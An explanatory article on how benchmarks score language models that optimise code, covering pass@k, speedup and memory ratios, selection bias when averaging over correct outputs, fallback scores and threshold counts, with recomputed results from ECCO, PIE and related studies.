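# Benchmarking automated code optimisation: scoring speed, memory and correctness together

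## What is measured when a program is optimised automatically?

Code optimisation means rewriting a computer program so that it runs faster or needs less memory while its results stay the same. Compilers, which translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a processor, have done part of this work automatically for decades. They refine the method a program uses but rarely replace it with a better one, so programmers have had to choose the method themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can also attempt to choose a better method, since they take a program as text and return a new program as text.

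A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For code optimisation, the score depends on whether the new program still gives the right results, how long it runs, and how much memory it uses. Longer running times use more electricity and keep people waiting, and memory is scarce on phones and embedded devices. A program has to be correct before its speed or memory use matters, because a fast program that gives wrong answers is useless.

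### Editing a program or writing one

Researchers set models two rather different tasks under the name of efficiency. One is editing, where the model receives a working program and has to return a better one. In *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) built PIE, a collection of such tasks, from C++ programs submitted to programming competitions. They paired each programmer's successive accepted answers to the same problem and kept the pairs in which the later answer took over 10 per cent less time. The model has to improve the slower program in each pair.

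In the other job, the model writes a new program from a description in ordinary language, and the evaluator checks whether the program is efficient. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 problems of this kind from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews.

Scores mean different things when a model edits an existing program and when it writes one from a description. An edit is compared with the original program, and a model that returns the original unchanged passes every test with no gain or loss. A model writing from a description has no such fallback, and the evaluator has to find a comparison elsewhere, usually a good human solution. Huang and colleagues used top-starred answers from LeetCode's discussion forum. *ECCO* (Waghjale, Veerendranath and colleagues, 2024) tests both tasks, and all six models prompted in the study produced correct programs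 more often when they had one to start from.

### The parts of a task

Shypula and colleagues open with a very small task, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The obvious program loops through the numbers and keeps a running total. A better one computes N(N+1)/2 directly. The table compares the parts of this task with those of a task on a software repository, the complete source code of a real project. The repository tasks come from *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025).

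| Part | Sum of 1 to N | Repository task of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline program | The loop | The project just before an expert sped it up |
| Reference solution | The formula N(N+1)/2 | The expert's own change |
| Correctness tests | N = 1 gives 1; N = 10 gives 55 | The project's existing tests that exercise the changed code |
| Performance test | N = 1,000,000,000 | A hand-written script that runs the slow operation |

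A workload is a specific input and configuration used to time the program. A task may have one workload or many. The reference solution shows how much improvement is possible, but any program that passes the correctness tests counts, even if it uses a different method.

Ma and colleagues keep correctness tests separate from performance tests because the two have conflicting requirements. Developers want their project's tests to finish within moments so that they can run them after every small change, but tests that short seldom show whether a function is slow.

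Repository tasks are also far larger than the toy example suggests. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from Python data libraries, in which the median task involves 197,000 lines of code in 383 files. The expert's change edits about 40 of those lines, in three files, so much of the difficulty is finding where to edit. The median task has ten correctness tests and six configurations for measuring performance.

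### Counting correct programs

A language model generates its output partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program once and a wrong one the next time. The usual measure of correctness, pass@k, accounts for this by giving the probability that at least one of k outputs for a task passes every test. When k = 1, it is the pass rate.

The direct way to estimate pass@k is to draw k outputs and look, but the result jumps about from one attempt to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore draw a larger number n of outputs for each task, count the c that pass, and compute

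pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k outputs that miss every correct one.

Suppose a model produces five outputs and two of them pass. There are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Calculating pass@2 from the observed pass rate of 2/5 instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64. This is too low because it allows the same failed output to be drawn twice, and Chen and colleagues prove that this method is biased.

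The score depends heavily on k, the number of outputs allowed per problem. Chen and colleagues tested their model Codex on HumanEval, the set of Python problems published with their paper. It solved 28.8 per cent of the problems with one output each and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. Achieving the higher figure in practice would require somebody to pick out the working program from the hundred. Evaluators of optimisation mostly report pass@1. Ma and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that nobody maintaining a project has time to review several versions of one change.

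When the task is to edit a program that is already correct, a model could score 100 per cent on pass@1 by changing nothing. Pass@1 is therefore informative only alongside a measure of what the edit achieved.

### Ratios of time and memory

That measure is normally a ratio. The speedup of an edit is the old running time divided by the new one, and the memory reduction is the old memory use divided by the new one:

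speedup = baseline time / new time

memory reduction = baseline memory / new memory

For both speedup and memory reduction, a value above 1 is an improvement. A program whose running time drops from 10 seconds to 5 has a speedup of 2, and one whose memory use drops from 200 megabytes to 50 has a memory reduction of 4. Memory use changes during a run, so calculating memory reduction also requires choosing between the peak and some kind of average.

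Many reports give percentages of time saved instead. The conversion is: time saved = 1 − 1/speedup.

| Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −100% (takes twice as long) |
| 1.11 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

"Twice as fast" and "50 per cent less time" are the same result. "50 per cent faster" is best avoided, because some readers will take it as a speedup of 1.5 and others as a speedup of 2. Speedup and percentage of time saved also give different impressions of large gains. Raising the speedup from 10 to 100 makes the program ten times as fast as before, but saves only another 9 per cent of the original time.

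Some authors invert the ratio. Huang and colleagues divide the running time of the model's program by that of the human reference, so a value above 1 means the model's program is slower. They report that programs by GPT-4, then among OpenAI's strongest models, took on average 3.12 times as long as the reference. A single program with that ratio has a speedup of 1/3.12, or 0.32, relative to the human solution. Ma and colleagues instead divide the model's speedup by the expert's. If the expert made a workload 5 times faster and the model made it 1.2 times faster, the model scores 0.24.

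The original and edited programs must run under the same conditions, including the same compiler setup. Shypula and colleagues compile every program, original and edited, with a high level of automatic optimisation, so their speedups include only what the edit adds to the compiler's own improvements.

### Growth rates

A single speedup figure can be misleading, because the gain from a better method usually depends on the size of the input. Computer scientists use growth rates to describe how running time depends on input size. A program runs in O(n) time if, for large inputs, its running time grows at most in proportion to the input size n. At O(n²), ten times the input can take a hundred times as long. At O(1), the running time stays below a fixed limit however large the input gets.

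A loop that sums the numbers from 1 to N performs N additions, so it takes O(N) time. The formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum with one addition, one multiplication and one division for any N, so it takes O(1) time. Suppose that an addition takes a billionth of a second and that each program needs a thousandth of a second to start up and read its input.

| N | Loop | Formula | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
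| 1,000 | 1.001 ms | 1 ms | 1.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 ms | 1 ms | 2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,001 ms | 1 ms | 1,001 |

The edit is the same in every row. Its speedup is anything from undetectable to a thousandfold, depending on the workload.

A better growth rate does not guarantee a large speedup, because big-O notation leaves out constant factors and doesn't describe performance on small inputs. In *GSO*, a benchmark of repository tasks, Shetty, Jain and colleagues describe a model's edit to Pillow, a Python image library. The edit changed how the library counts the frames in a file, which reduced the growth rate from O(n²) to O(n) and gave a measured speedup of about 4.2 times.

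### From correctness to whole repositories

At first, benchmarks measured only correctness. HumanEval (2021) consisted of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. PIE added running time in 2023, and EffiBench and ECCO added memory in 2024, all using short, self-contained programs. In 2025, GSO (102 tasks), *SWE-Perf* (140 tasks) and SWE-fficiency (498 tasks) moved to real repositories. Sarıkayak and colleagues point out that these three measure only running time, and their own 2026 benchmark of 102 tasks measures memory as well. By then, the older correctness tests no longer distinguished good models from better ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, considers even an extended version of HumanEval useful only for comparison with earlier work. Kadam also re-tested thirteen current models and found that the security and maintainability of their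 code rose with general capability but its efficiency did not, so a high pass rate is a poor indicator of speed.

### Why the three quantities can conflict

Programmers often make a program faster by having it use more memory. For example, a program might have a list of a million numbers and need the sums of a thousand stretches of it, each half a million numbers long. Adding up each stretch separately takes about 500 million additions. The program can instead store the running total at each position, which takes a million additions, and then find each sum with a single subtraction. This takes roughly 500 times less arithmetic, but the running totals need a second list as long as the first. Memory use roughly doubles, which is a memory reduction of about 0.5.

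The trade between speed and memory is common but not inevitable. Huang and colleagues describe a counting problem with two parameters, n and k, for which GPT-3.5 filled in a complete table of n by k entries, while the human reference kept little more than two rows. With both parameters at 1,000, that is about a million entries against two thousand. Both programs do an amount of work proportional to n times k, so the human reference uses less memory without its running time growing at a faster rate.

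Evidence is mixed on whether models rank differently on running time than on memory. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) reports results for several models in five programming languages. In Java, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best running time in most categories of problem, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average memory use in every category. Huang and colleagues found that their rankings by time and by memory broadly agreed. However, their peak memory results left little room for disagreement, because all 42 models averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 times the peak memory of the human reference.

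Speed can also conflict with correctness, even in a program that sums the integers from 1 to N. The fast program that Shypula and colleagues print stores N as an ordinary C++ integer, which on most machines has 32 bits and cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. The formula multiplies before it divides, and from N = 46,341 the product N(N+1) is too large. The loop never computes that product, so with a 32-bit running total it stays correct up to N = 65,535. For N = 50,000 the loop gives 1,250,025,000, and the formula typically gives −897,458,648. A benchmark whose correctness tests stop at N = 10,000 would pass both programs and record a large speedup for the formula. Switching to 64-bit integers repairs the formula but doubles the memory per number. The increase is negligible for a single number, but a list of a hundred million would need another 400 megabytes.

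## Why do separate pass rates and speedups mislead?

Many evaluations report the pass rate separately from the speedup among correct programs, which is the average speedup over the outputs that passed the correctness tests. Models fail on different tasks, so this average covers a different set of tasks for each model.

Suppose two models edit the same ten programs. Two of the programs contain an obvious inefficiency, and the other eight have little room for improvement. Model A edits all ten correctly. Model B improves the two easy ones, though by less than A does, and breaks the rest.

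| | Speedup on the two easy tasks | Speedup on the other eight | Pass rate | Speedup among correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 1.25 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Model B | 3 | (wrong) | 20% | 3 |

A does better on every task, yet B has the higher average speedup. Breaking one of A's eight modest edits would even raise A's average from 1.8 to 1.86. This is a selection effect, because a model's failures determine which tasks enter its average. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-performance computing programs, reports the mean running time over correct programs, so it has to leave that figure undefined for a model that gets nothing right.

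Papers still commonly average speedup over correct programs only. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a study of ways to choose among many generated programs, reports this average, but also reports the share of samples that are both correct and faster. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), which tests 16 models on data-science code, calls the problem "conditioned selection bias". GPT-5.4 solves the most tasks, 66.9 per cent, and scores 71.7 for efficiency on the tasks it solves. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini solves 47 fewer tasks and scores 71.6. These similar scores don't show that the two models write equally efficient programs, because GPT-5.4's average includes tasks that GPT-5.4-mini failed.

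To correct for this, *DSEffi-Bench* compares models two at a time, on the tasks that both solve. In the example above, this would leave the two easy tasks, and A would win. The comparison ignores the eight programs that B broke, so it still needs a pass rate beside it. It also uses a different set of tasks for each pair of models, so it may not produce a ranking, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

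### How ECCO tested optimisation

The tables in ECCO, the 2024 benchmark of Python programs, can help show how much the selection effect matters because they list pass rates and speedups side by side for many methods. To show what can go wrong, Waghjale and colleagues use a program that looks for a number in a sorted list. The baseline checks the entries one by one. A binary search checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. For a million entries, it needs about 20 steps instead of up to a million.

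Binary search is also easy to get wrong. A program can mistakenly stop when one entry remains, without checking it. Searching for 9 in the list 2, 5, 7, 9, it examines 5, then 7, and then reports that 9 is absent. It runs as fast as a correct binary search. Waghjale and colleagues call edits that speed up a program but break it spurious optimisations, and they investigated whether any method could make programs faster without producing them.

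They took their programs from CodeNet, IBM's collection of answers to programming competitions, and paired slower and faster answers to the same problem. They reran the programs and dropped any pair in which the "fast" answer was slower. The test set has 794 pairs from 49 problems. (The scores for writing programs from a description are all multiples of 1/48, so that task seems to have used only 48 problems.) Each problem has about three public tests, which a method may use while it works, and 20 private tests, which decide the score.

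All programs ran in Judge0, a code-execution system, on one type of rented Amazon server with two virtual processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Anyone can rent the same type of machine and repeat the measurements. The PIE benchmark instead uses a processor simulator, which works for compiled languages such as C++ but not for Python.

The study covers GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model first edited the program as instructed. Waghjale and colleagues then tried three ways of having the model revise its edit. In self-refinement, the model critiques its program in English, then revises the program to address the critique. In execution refinement, it revises the program after receiving the results of the public tests, with running times, memory use and any error messages. In the combined method, the model receives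 those results, writes a critique based on them, and then revises the program.

Each cell below gives pass@1 in per cent, then speedup, then memory reduction.

| Model | First edit | Self-refinement | Execution refinement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 49.4 / 1.49 / 1.24 | 26.7 / 1.55 / 1.30 | 39.5 / 1.49 / 1.23 | 26.1 / 2.13 / 1.26 |
| CodeGemma | 42.5 / 1.43 / 1.10 | 15.1 / 2.08 / 1.15 | 33.2 / 1.59 / 1.12 | 29.8 / 1.54 / 1.14 |
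| WizardCoder | 34.2 / 1.58 / 1.18 | 8.5 / 2.16 / 1.23 | 20.9 / 1.60 / 1.13 | 18.3 / 2.90 / 1.30 |
| CodeLLaMa | 57.5 / 1.44 / 1.11 | 15.8 / 2.02 / 1.22 | 54.6 / 1.51 / 1.12 | 16.2 / 1.37 / 1.02 |
| DeepseekCoder | 29.8 / 2.11 / 1.28 | 13.6 / 2.73 / 1.35 | 27.4 / 2.34 / 1.24 | 19.6 / 3.54 / 1.37 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 / 1.64 / 1.10 | 47.8 / 2.72 / 1.25 | 60.8 / 2.19 / 1.22 | 58.8 / 2.39 / 1.22 |

Self-refinement raised the speedup and memory reduction of all six models but lowered every pass rate. For WizardCoder, the number of correct edits fell from about 270 of the 794 to fewer than 70. Execution refinement reduced correctness the least. Waghjale and colleagues attribute this to the test results, which show a model that its program is wrong more reliably than a critique in English does. The pass rate kept falling with further rounds of revision, up to four.

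Worked examples in the instruction could have a similar effect. With two examples, the pass rate of CodeLLaMa's first edits fell from 57.5 to 22.5 per cent, while their speedup rose from 1.44 to 1.63.

Fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of the task, had the opposite effect. A 7-billion-parameter CodeLLaMa trained on pairs of slow and fast programs reached a pass rate of 43.0 per cent, a speedup of 1.11 and a memory reduction of 1.01. Adding test results to the training examples raised these to 45.0, 1.41 and 1.04. A third variant, trained on several successive answers by the same programmer, scored 70.2, 1.01 and 1.00. DeepseekCoder trained in this third way scored 69.8, 1.01 and 1.00. These are the highest pass rates for editing in the study, but the programs became practically no faster. Ranking by pass rate alone would put these least useful optimisers first.

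### Recomputing the speedups

Some of these conflicts disappear if each wrong output counts as a speedup of 1.0, on the reasoning that a programmer would discard it and keep the baseline program. This value is called a fallback score. If p is the pass rate as a fraction and s is the speedup among correct programs, the average over all outputs is

p·s + (1 − p) = 1 + p(s − 1)

For WizardCoder's first edits, p is 0.342 and s is 1.58, which gives 1 + 0.342 × 0.58 = 1.20. Applied to every cell of the editing table, and assuming that the published speedups are averages over correct outputs, the formula gives these values:

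| Model | First edit | Self-refinement | Execution refinement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.29 |
| CodeGemma | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| WizardCoder | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.35 |
| CodeLLaMa | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| DeepseekCoder | 1.33 | 1.24 | 1.37 | 1.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.43 | 1.82 | 1.72 | 1.82 |

For five of the six models, self-refinement now looks harmful instead of helpful. WizardCoder drops from 1.20 to 1.10 and CodeLLaMa from 1.25 to 1.16. Only GPT-4o improves, from 1.43 to 1.82, so its published speedup correctly indicated an improvement even though its pass rate fell by almost 19 points.

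The formula shows why, because it multiplies the pass rate by the gain, s − 1. WizardCoder's gain doubled, from 0.58 to 1.16, but its pass rate fell by three quarters. It would have needed a speedup of about 3.3 to break even. GPT-4o kept more than 70 per cent of its pass rate while its gain grew 2.7 times, so the product rose.

A lower pass rate therefore doesn't prove that a method is worse. With the combined method, WizardCoder lost nearly half of its correct programs, but its score still rose from 1.20 to 1.35 because the remaining programs were much faster. The recomputation also changes the ranking of the models. DeepseekCoder has the highest published speedup for first edits, 2.11 against 1.64 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o leads after the recomputation, 1.43 to 1.33. The third fine-tuning variant scores 1.01 despite its many correct programs.

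The recomputed values are probably a little low because PIE also gives a score of 1.0 to programs that are correct but slower than the baseline. The published averages don't include the individual speedups needed to make that adjustment.

### Which outputs entered ECCO's averages?

The recomputation assumes that the published speedups are averages over correct outputs only. In ECCO, Waghjale and colleagues define speedup as a ratio for a single pair of programs and do not say which pairs they average. They write that they adopt the measure from PIE, which averages over all outputs and counts each failure as a speedup of 1.0. If ECCO did the same, the published speedups would already account for wrong programs, and the recomputation would count failures twice.

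If that reading were right, an average speedup of 2.16 over all outputs, of which only 8.5 per cent are correct, would mean that WizardCoder's correct programs were on average 14.6 times as fast as the originals after self-refinement, compared with 2.7 times before it. Their average memory reduction would also have to rise from 1.5 to 3.7. Such large gains from self-refinement seem very unlikely for a fairly weak model.

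A third possibility is that wrong programs entered the average with their measured running times. The appendix gives some reason to suspect this. It lists the percentage of pairs in which the new program was faster than the old one and the percentage in which it used less memory. For CodeGemma after self-refinement, 15.1 per cent of outputs pass the tests, but 18.2 per cent count as faster and 29.3 per cent as using less memory. For WizardCoder the three figures are 8.5, 16.1 and 24.4 per cent. For both models, the speed and memory figures could exceed the pass rate only if wrong programs counted as improved or if those figures are percentages of the correct programs alone. The second explanation would fit the assumption behind the recomputation.

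The results for writing programs from a description give better evidence that the efficiency averages cover only correct programs. For this task, Waghjale and colleagues measure efficiency as the percentage of human answers that a program beats. StarCoder2 solved 2.1 per cent of the problems, or one out of 48, both after self-refinement and under the combined method, and its average score for running time was 5.79 both times. Two averages over 48 programs would be unlikely to match to two decimal places, but two averages that each cover a single program, for the same problem, easily could. If the averages do cover only correct programs, as seems likely, the best memory score in the study, 99.42 for CodeLLaMa after self-refinement, rests on one program.

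Whether the same holds for editing is uncertain. Waghjale and colleagues repeat the ratio on their project page but give no rule for averaging it. In their code repository's description, they name the script that scores the edits, edit_eval.py, but don't explain how it treats failures. The published numbers are most plausibly averages over correct outputs, and anyone who needs the exact values can check the script. If the averages include wrong programs, readers cannot recover the speedup of the correct ones from the tables.

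Small differences in these scores may only reflect variation between runs. Waghjale and colleagues repeated DeepseekCoder's editing runs three times to measure this variation and obtained a pass rate of 32.9 per cent and a memory reduction of 1.10, compared with 29.8 per cent and 1.28 in the main results. CodeGemma's recomputed drop from 1.18 to 1.16 is too small to mean anything, but GPT-4o's rise of 0.4 is large enough to be meaningful.

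### Does optimisation still cost correctness?

The problem has persisted since ECCO, though the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier and a stronger model might break programs less often. In *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024) used the term "optimization tax" for the risk a model always takes of breaking a working program when it tries to speed it up. One of their comparisons used GPT-4 with two different prompts. When the model received a plain instruction to improve PIE's C++ programs, 75.3 per cent of its outputs were correct and 12.4 per cent were both correct and at least 10 per cent faster. When it first had to reason about a strategy, the share of correct outputs fell to 48.7 per cent, while the share that were also at least 10 per cent faster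 rose to 23.4 per cent.

Newer models sacrifice much less correctness for speed. *PerfCoder* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the same benchmark. GPT-4 produced correct programs 63.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5 93.7 per cent, and the average speedup, with failures counted as 1, rose from 1.32 to 1.96. GPT-4's pass rate differs from the one that Ye and colleagues report, so the set-up evidently matters too. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to propose optimisation strategies for GPT-5 to carry out, which raised both GPT-5's pass rate, to 98.0 per cent, and its average speedup, to 4.82.

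Methods that sacrifice correctness can do harm even when the underlying model is good. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites results for ECCO's method on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. On EvalPerf, a benchmark of code efficiency, the method lowered the pass rate from 85.6 to 63.6 per cent and raised the efficiency score only from 80.9 to 82.2. On Mercury, another efficiency benchmark, both figures fell.

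Feng and colleagues then showed that the balance between correctness and speed depends partly on the training data. They started with a 7-billion-parameter version of the model that passed 77.5 per cent of EvalPerf's tasks and had an efficiency score of 77.6, and trained it on pairs of programs. When every pair contrasted a correct program with a wrong one, the pass rate rose to 87.2 per cent and the efficiency score to 84.6. When half of the pairs instead contrasted a faster correct program with a slower one, the pass rate was 81.9 per cent and the efficiency score 87.6. With only speed pairs, the pass rate fell to 74.7 per cent, below where it started, and the efficiency score was 84.8. Training for correctness first and speed afterwards gave better results than the even mixture on both measures, with a pass rate of 84.3 per cent and an efficiency score of 88.8.

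Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at Meta reached a similar conclusion about training by trial and reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, they report that simply adding running time to the reward yields programs that are barely faster and may fail more often. After redesigning the tests, the reward and the training procedure, they obtained faster programs with no loss in correctness scores. The optimisation tax is common when a model is pushed towards speed, but these experiments show that it can be avoided.

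### What separate figures are good for

The pass rate and the speedup among correct programs are still worth publishing, because a combined score can show that a method did badly but not why. CodeGemma's recomputed score in ECCO is 1.16 both after self-refinement and under the combined method. However, the combined method produced about twice as many correct programs as self-refinement (29.8 per cent against 15.1 per cent), with a lower speedup among them (1.54 against 2.08). These separate figures show that self-refinement most needs a way to catch mistakes.

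Ye and colleagues used separate figures to decide what to work on. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on two sets of paired slow and fast programs. When both programs in a pair came from the same programmer, as in PIE, 46.5 per cent of the outputs were correct and 31.2 per cent were both correct and at least 10 per cent faster. About a third of the correct programs therefore missed that speed threshold. When the pairs combined different programmers' answers to the same problem, the figures rose to 61.6 and 58.9 per cent. Nearly every correct program then met the threshold, so the obvious way to raise the speedup further was to repair the incorrect ones.

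Their repair method, anchor verification, relies on the slow but correct program that comes with an optimisation task. A language model reads the slow program and writes test inputs, including unusual cases. The slow program runs on those inputs, and its outputs become the expected answers. The fast program then runs on the same inputs. If it fails, the model receives the error and revises the fast program.

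With DeepSeek-V3 as the revising model, one round of anchor verification raised the share of correct programs from 61.6 to 74.5 per cent. Five rounds raised it to 79.2 per cent, which still left about one program in five incorrect. One round also raised the average speedup, with failures counted as 1, from 5.22 to 6.08. Running the slow program to get the expected answers was an important part of the method. When the model predicted these answers instead, about 16 per cent of its predictions were wrong, and the share of correct programs reached only 70.9 per cent. When the experiment was repeated with Python programs, one round raised the share from 89.3 to 95.4 per cent.

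Ye and colleagues also examined 100 failed programs. Sixteen did not compile, 31 computed the right result but read their input or printed their output in the wrong format, and 53 computed the wrong result. A formatting error is far easier to fix than a flawed algorithm, but an average speedup does not distinguish between the two.

Averaging failures with successes can also favour a model that few people would want to use unsupervised. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, their own 7-billion-parameter model, PerfCoder, has an average speedup of 2.50 when failures count as 1, ahead of GPT-5 working alone at 1.96. But PerfCoder breaks 57 of every 100 programs, compared with about six for GPT-5. Working backwards from the pass rates, the average speedup among correct programs is about 4.5 for PerfCoder and 2.0 for GPT-5. A team could discard PerfCoder's failures and keep the larger gains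 if it had thorough tests, but otherwise it would end up running some of the broken programs.

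## How can correctness and speed be combined in one score?

A joint score gives every task a value, including those a model gets wrong, and averages these values, so a model can't raise its score by failing on tasks where it would have made only a modest improvement. Researchers have proposed many joint scores, which differ in the penalty for a failure and the credit for a very large speedup. These differences can change which model ranks first.

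Suppose two models edit the same five programs. Model A makes one program 10 times as fast, another 1.5 times as fast and a third 1.05 times as fast, and breaks the other two. Model B makes four programs twice as fast and returns a correct but slightly slower version of the fifth.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Speedups | 10, 1.5, 1.05, wrong, wrong | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0.9 |
| Pass rate | 60% | 100% |
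| Speedup among correct programs | 4.18 | 1.78 |
| Average with a fallback score of 1.0 | 2.91 | 1.80 |
| Share correct and at least 1.2 times as fast | 40% | 80% |

The last two rows are both joint scores, but they rank A and B differently. A has the higher average only because of a tenfold speedup on one program. Without that speedup, B would lead by 1.75 to 1.14.

### Averages with a fallback score

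PIE, the 2023 benchmark of C++ edits, uses the average in the fourth row. Each task gets

score = max(speedup, 1) if the program is correct, and 1 if it is wrong

and the benchmark reports the mean over all tasks. For model A, this is (10 + 1.5 + 1.05 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2.91. Model B's slower program counts as 1 instead of 0.9.

Shypula and colleagues also report the pass rate and "percent optimized", the percentage of programs that are both correct and at least 10 per cent faster. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the results show how the three measures interact. Their main figures use best of 8, which means the model produces eight edits of each program and the fastest one that passes every test counts.

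| Method | Edits per program | Average speedup | Correct | Correct and 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned | 1 | 2.95 | 38.6% | 32.0% |
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned | 8 | 5.65 | 71.0% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 1 | 2.53 | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 8 | 3.93 | 95.7% | 76.1% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1 | 3.02 | 61.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 8 | 6.86 | 95.1% | 87.6% |
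| Human programmers | – | 3.66 | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned CodeLlama was trained on programs labelled from 1 to 10 by how close each came to the fastest known solution, and at test time it was prompted for a 10. GPT-4 had no extra training, but its prompt contained four pairs of slow and fast programs, chosen for their similarity to the program to be edited. GPT-3.5 was trained on a small set of high-quality pairs plus some synthetic ones.

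With either one attempt or eight, CodeLlama has a higher average speedup than GPT-4, but GPT-4 produces more correct programs and speeds up more programs by at least 10 per cent. If we work backwards from the best-of-8 pass rates, CodeLlama's correct programs averaged about 7.6 times the original speed and GPT-4's about 4.1 times. In the overall average, CodeLlama's larger gains outweighed the 29 per cent of tasks on which all eight of its attempts failed.

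The number of attempts can change a ranking too. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 had a higher average speedup than GPT-3.5 with one attempt (1.32 against 1.25) but a slightly lower one with eight (1.58 against 1.60). Shypula and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's outputs varied less, so extra attempts helped it less. An average speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

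A fallback average also hides some very poor results. Before fine-tuning, CodeLlama 13B broke about 90 per cent of the programs when simply told to improve them, yet its average speedup was 1.00, the same score as a model that returned every program unchanged. The average also hides slowdowns, because no task can score below 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, reports that correct programs from even the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 0.88 times the baseline speed. Under PIE's rule, they would have averaged at least 1.

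### When is a fallback score fair?

If users have tests as good as the benchmark's and keep the baseline program whenever an edit fails, the fallback average is a reasonable estimate of the speedup they would get, ignoring the resources needed to generate and test the edits. It is then sensible to take risks. For example, an edit that has a 30 per cent chance of a fivefold speedup and is otherwise wrong has an expected score of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2, which is higher than the score of 2 for a certain twofold speedup.

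The same gamble is much worse if nobody notices the failures, because 70 per cent of the time the user would be running a program that gives wrong answers. A score of 1.0 is much too generous for that outcome. A fallback score is therefore fair only if failures would be detected in use.

The published averages allow a rough check of how much a ranking depends on this assumption. If p is the pass rate, counting each failure as 0 instead of 1 lowers the average by 1 − p. The table makes this adjustment for the two PIE methods with one edit per program, and for the two models that Yang and colleagues compared on the same benchmark. Programs that are correct but slower still count as 1.

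| | Failures count as 1 | Failures count as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, fine-tuned | 2.95 | 2.34 |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 2.53 | 2.32 |
| PerfCoder 7B | 2.50 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.96 | 1.90 |

In both comparisons, the less reliable model's lead almost disappears. Scoring a failure as 0 is still a mild penalty, since it treats a wrong answer like a program that never finishes. If each failure counted as −1, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would be clearly ahead. GPT-5 already leads in the percentage of programs that are correct and meaningfully faster, by 53.3% to 33.1%.

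How many failures a user would detect without tests depends partly on their type, because a program that doesn't compile is easier to notice than one that prints a wrong number. *HPC-Bench* counts these cases separately for scientific programs. Of 638 failed edits to single-threaded programs, 299 did not compile or failed while running, and 339 ran but produced the wrong output. For programs on graphics processors, 264 of 404 failures were programs that did not compile or failed while running. Without tests, a user would probably miss a large share of the failures. When a model writes a program from a description, there is no baseline program to keep, so benchmarks for that task usually give failures a score of 0.

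*HPC-Bench* uses 0 for editing too. Its Speedup@k is the expected speedup of the best of k outputs, and a task contributes 0 unless at least one output is correct and reaches a required speedup. The average can therefore fall below 1 even when every program that contributes is at least as fast as the baseline. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scores 0.94 on single-threaded programs with three outputs per task because about a third of the cases contribute 0. A fallback score of 1.0 would raise the average to about 1.27.

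In training, a fallback of 1.0 may encourage a model to make risky changes. Yang and colleagues use this fallback when they evaluate PerfCoder, but their training reward is −100 for a program that does not compile, −1 for one that is slower than the original, and the square of the speedup otherwise. The penalties discourage careless changes, while squaring the speedup still favours large gains. The formula has no separate case for a program that compiles but gives wrong answers.

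### Counting tasks above a threshold

The alternative to averaging speedups is to count successes. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, asked models to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. They wanted one measure that could rank a model with a few very fast correct kernels against a model with many slow ones. Their measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the program is correct and its speedup is greater than p:

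fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct program and speedup > p) / (number of tasks)

At p = 0 this is the pass rate, and at p = 1 it is the share of tasks on which the model's program is correct and faster than the baseline. Raising p makes the test harder. PIE's percent optimized is the same kind of measure, with the threshold fixed at a 10 per cent speedup.

A count protects against domination by one extreme result, because a tenfold speedup and a speedup of 1.3 count equally at p = 1.2. The price is that the size of the gain disappears, and the ranking can depend on the threshold. The two models from the opening example score as follows:

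| p | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |

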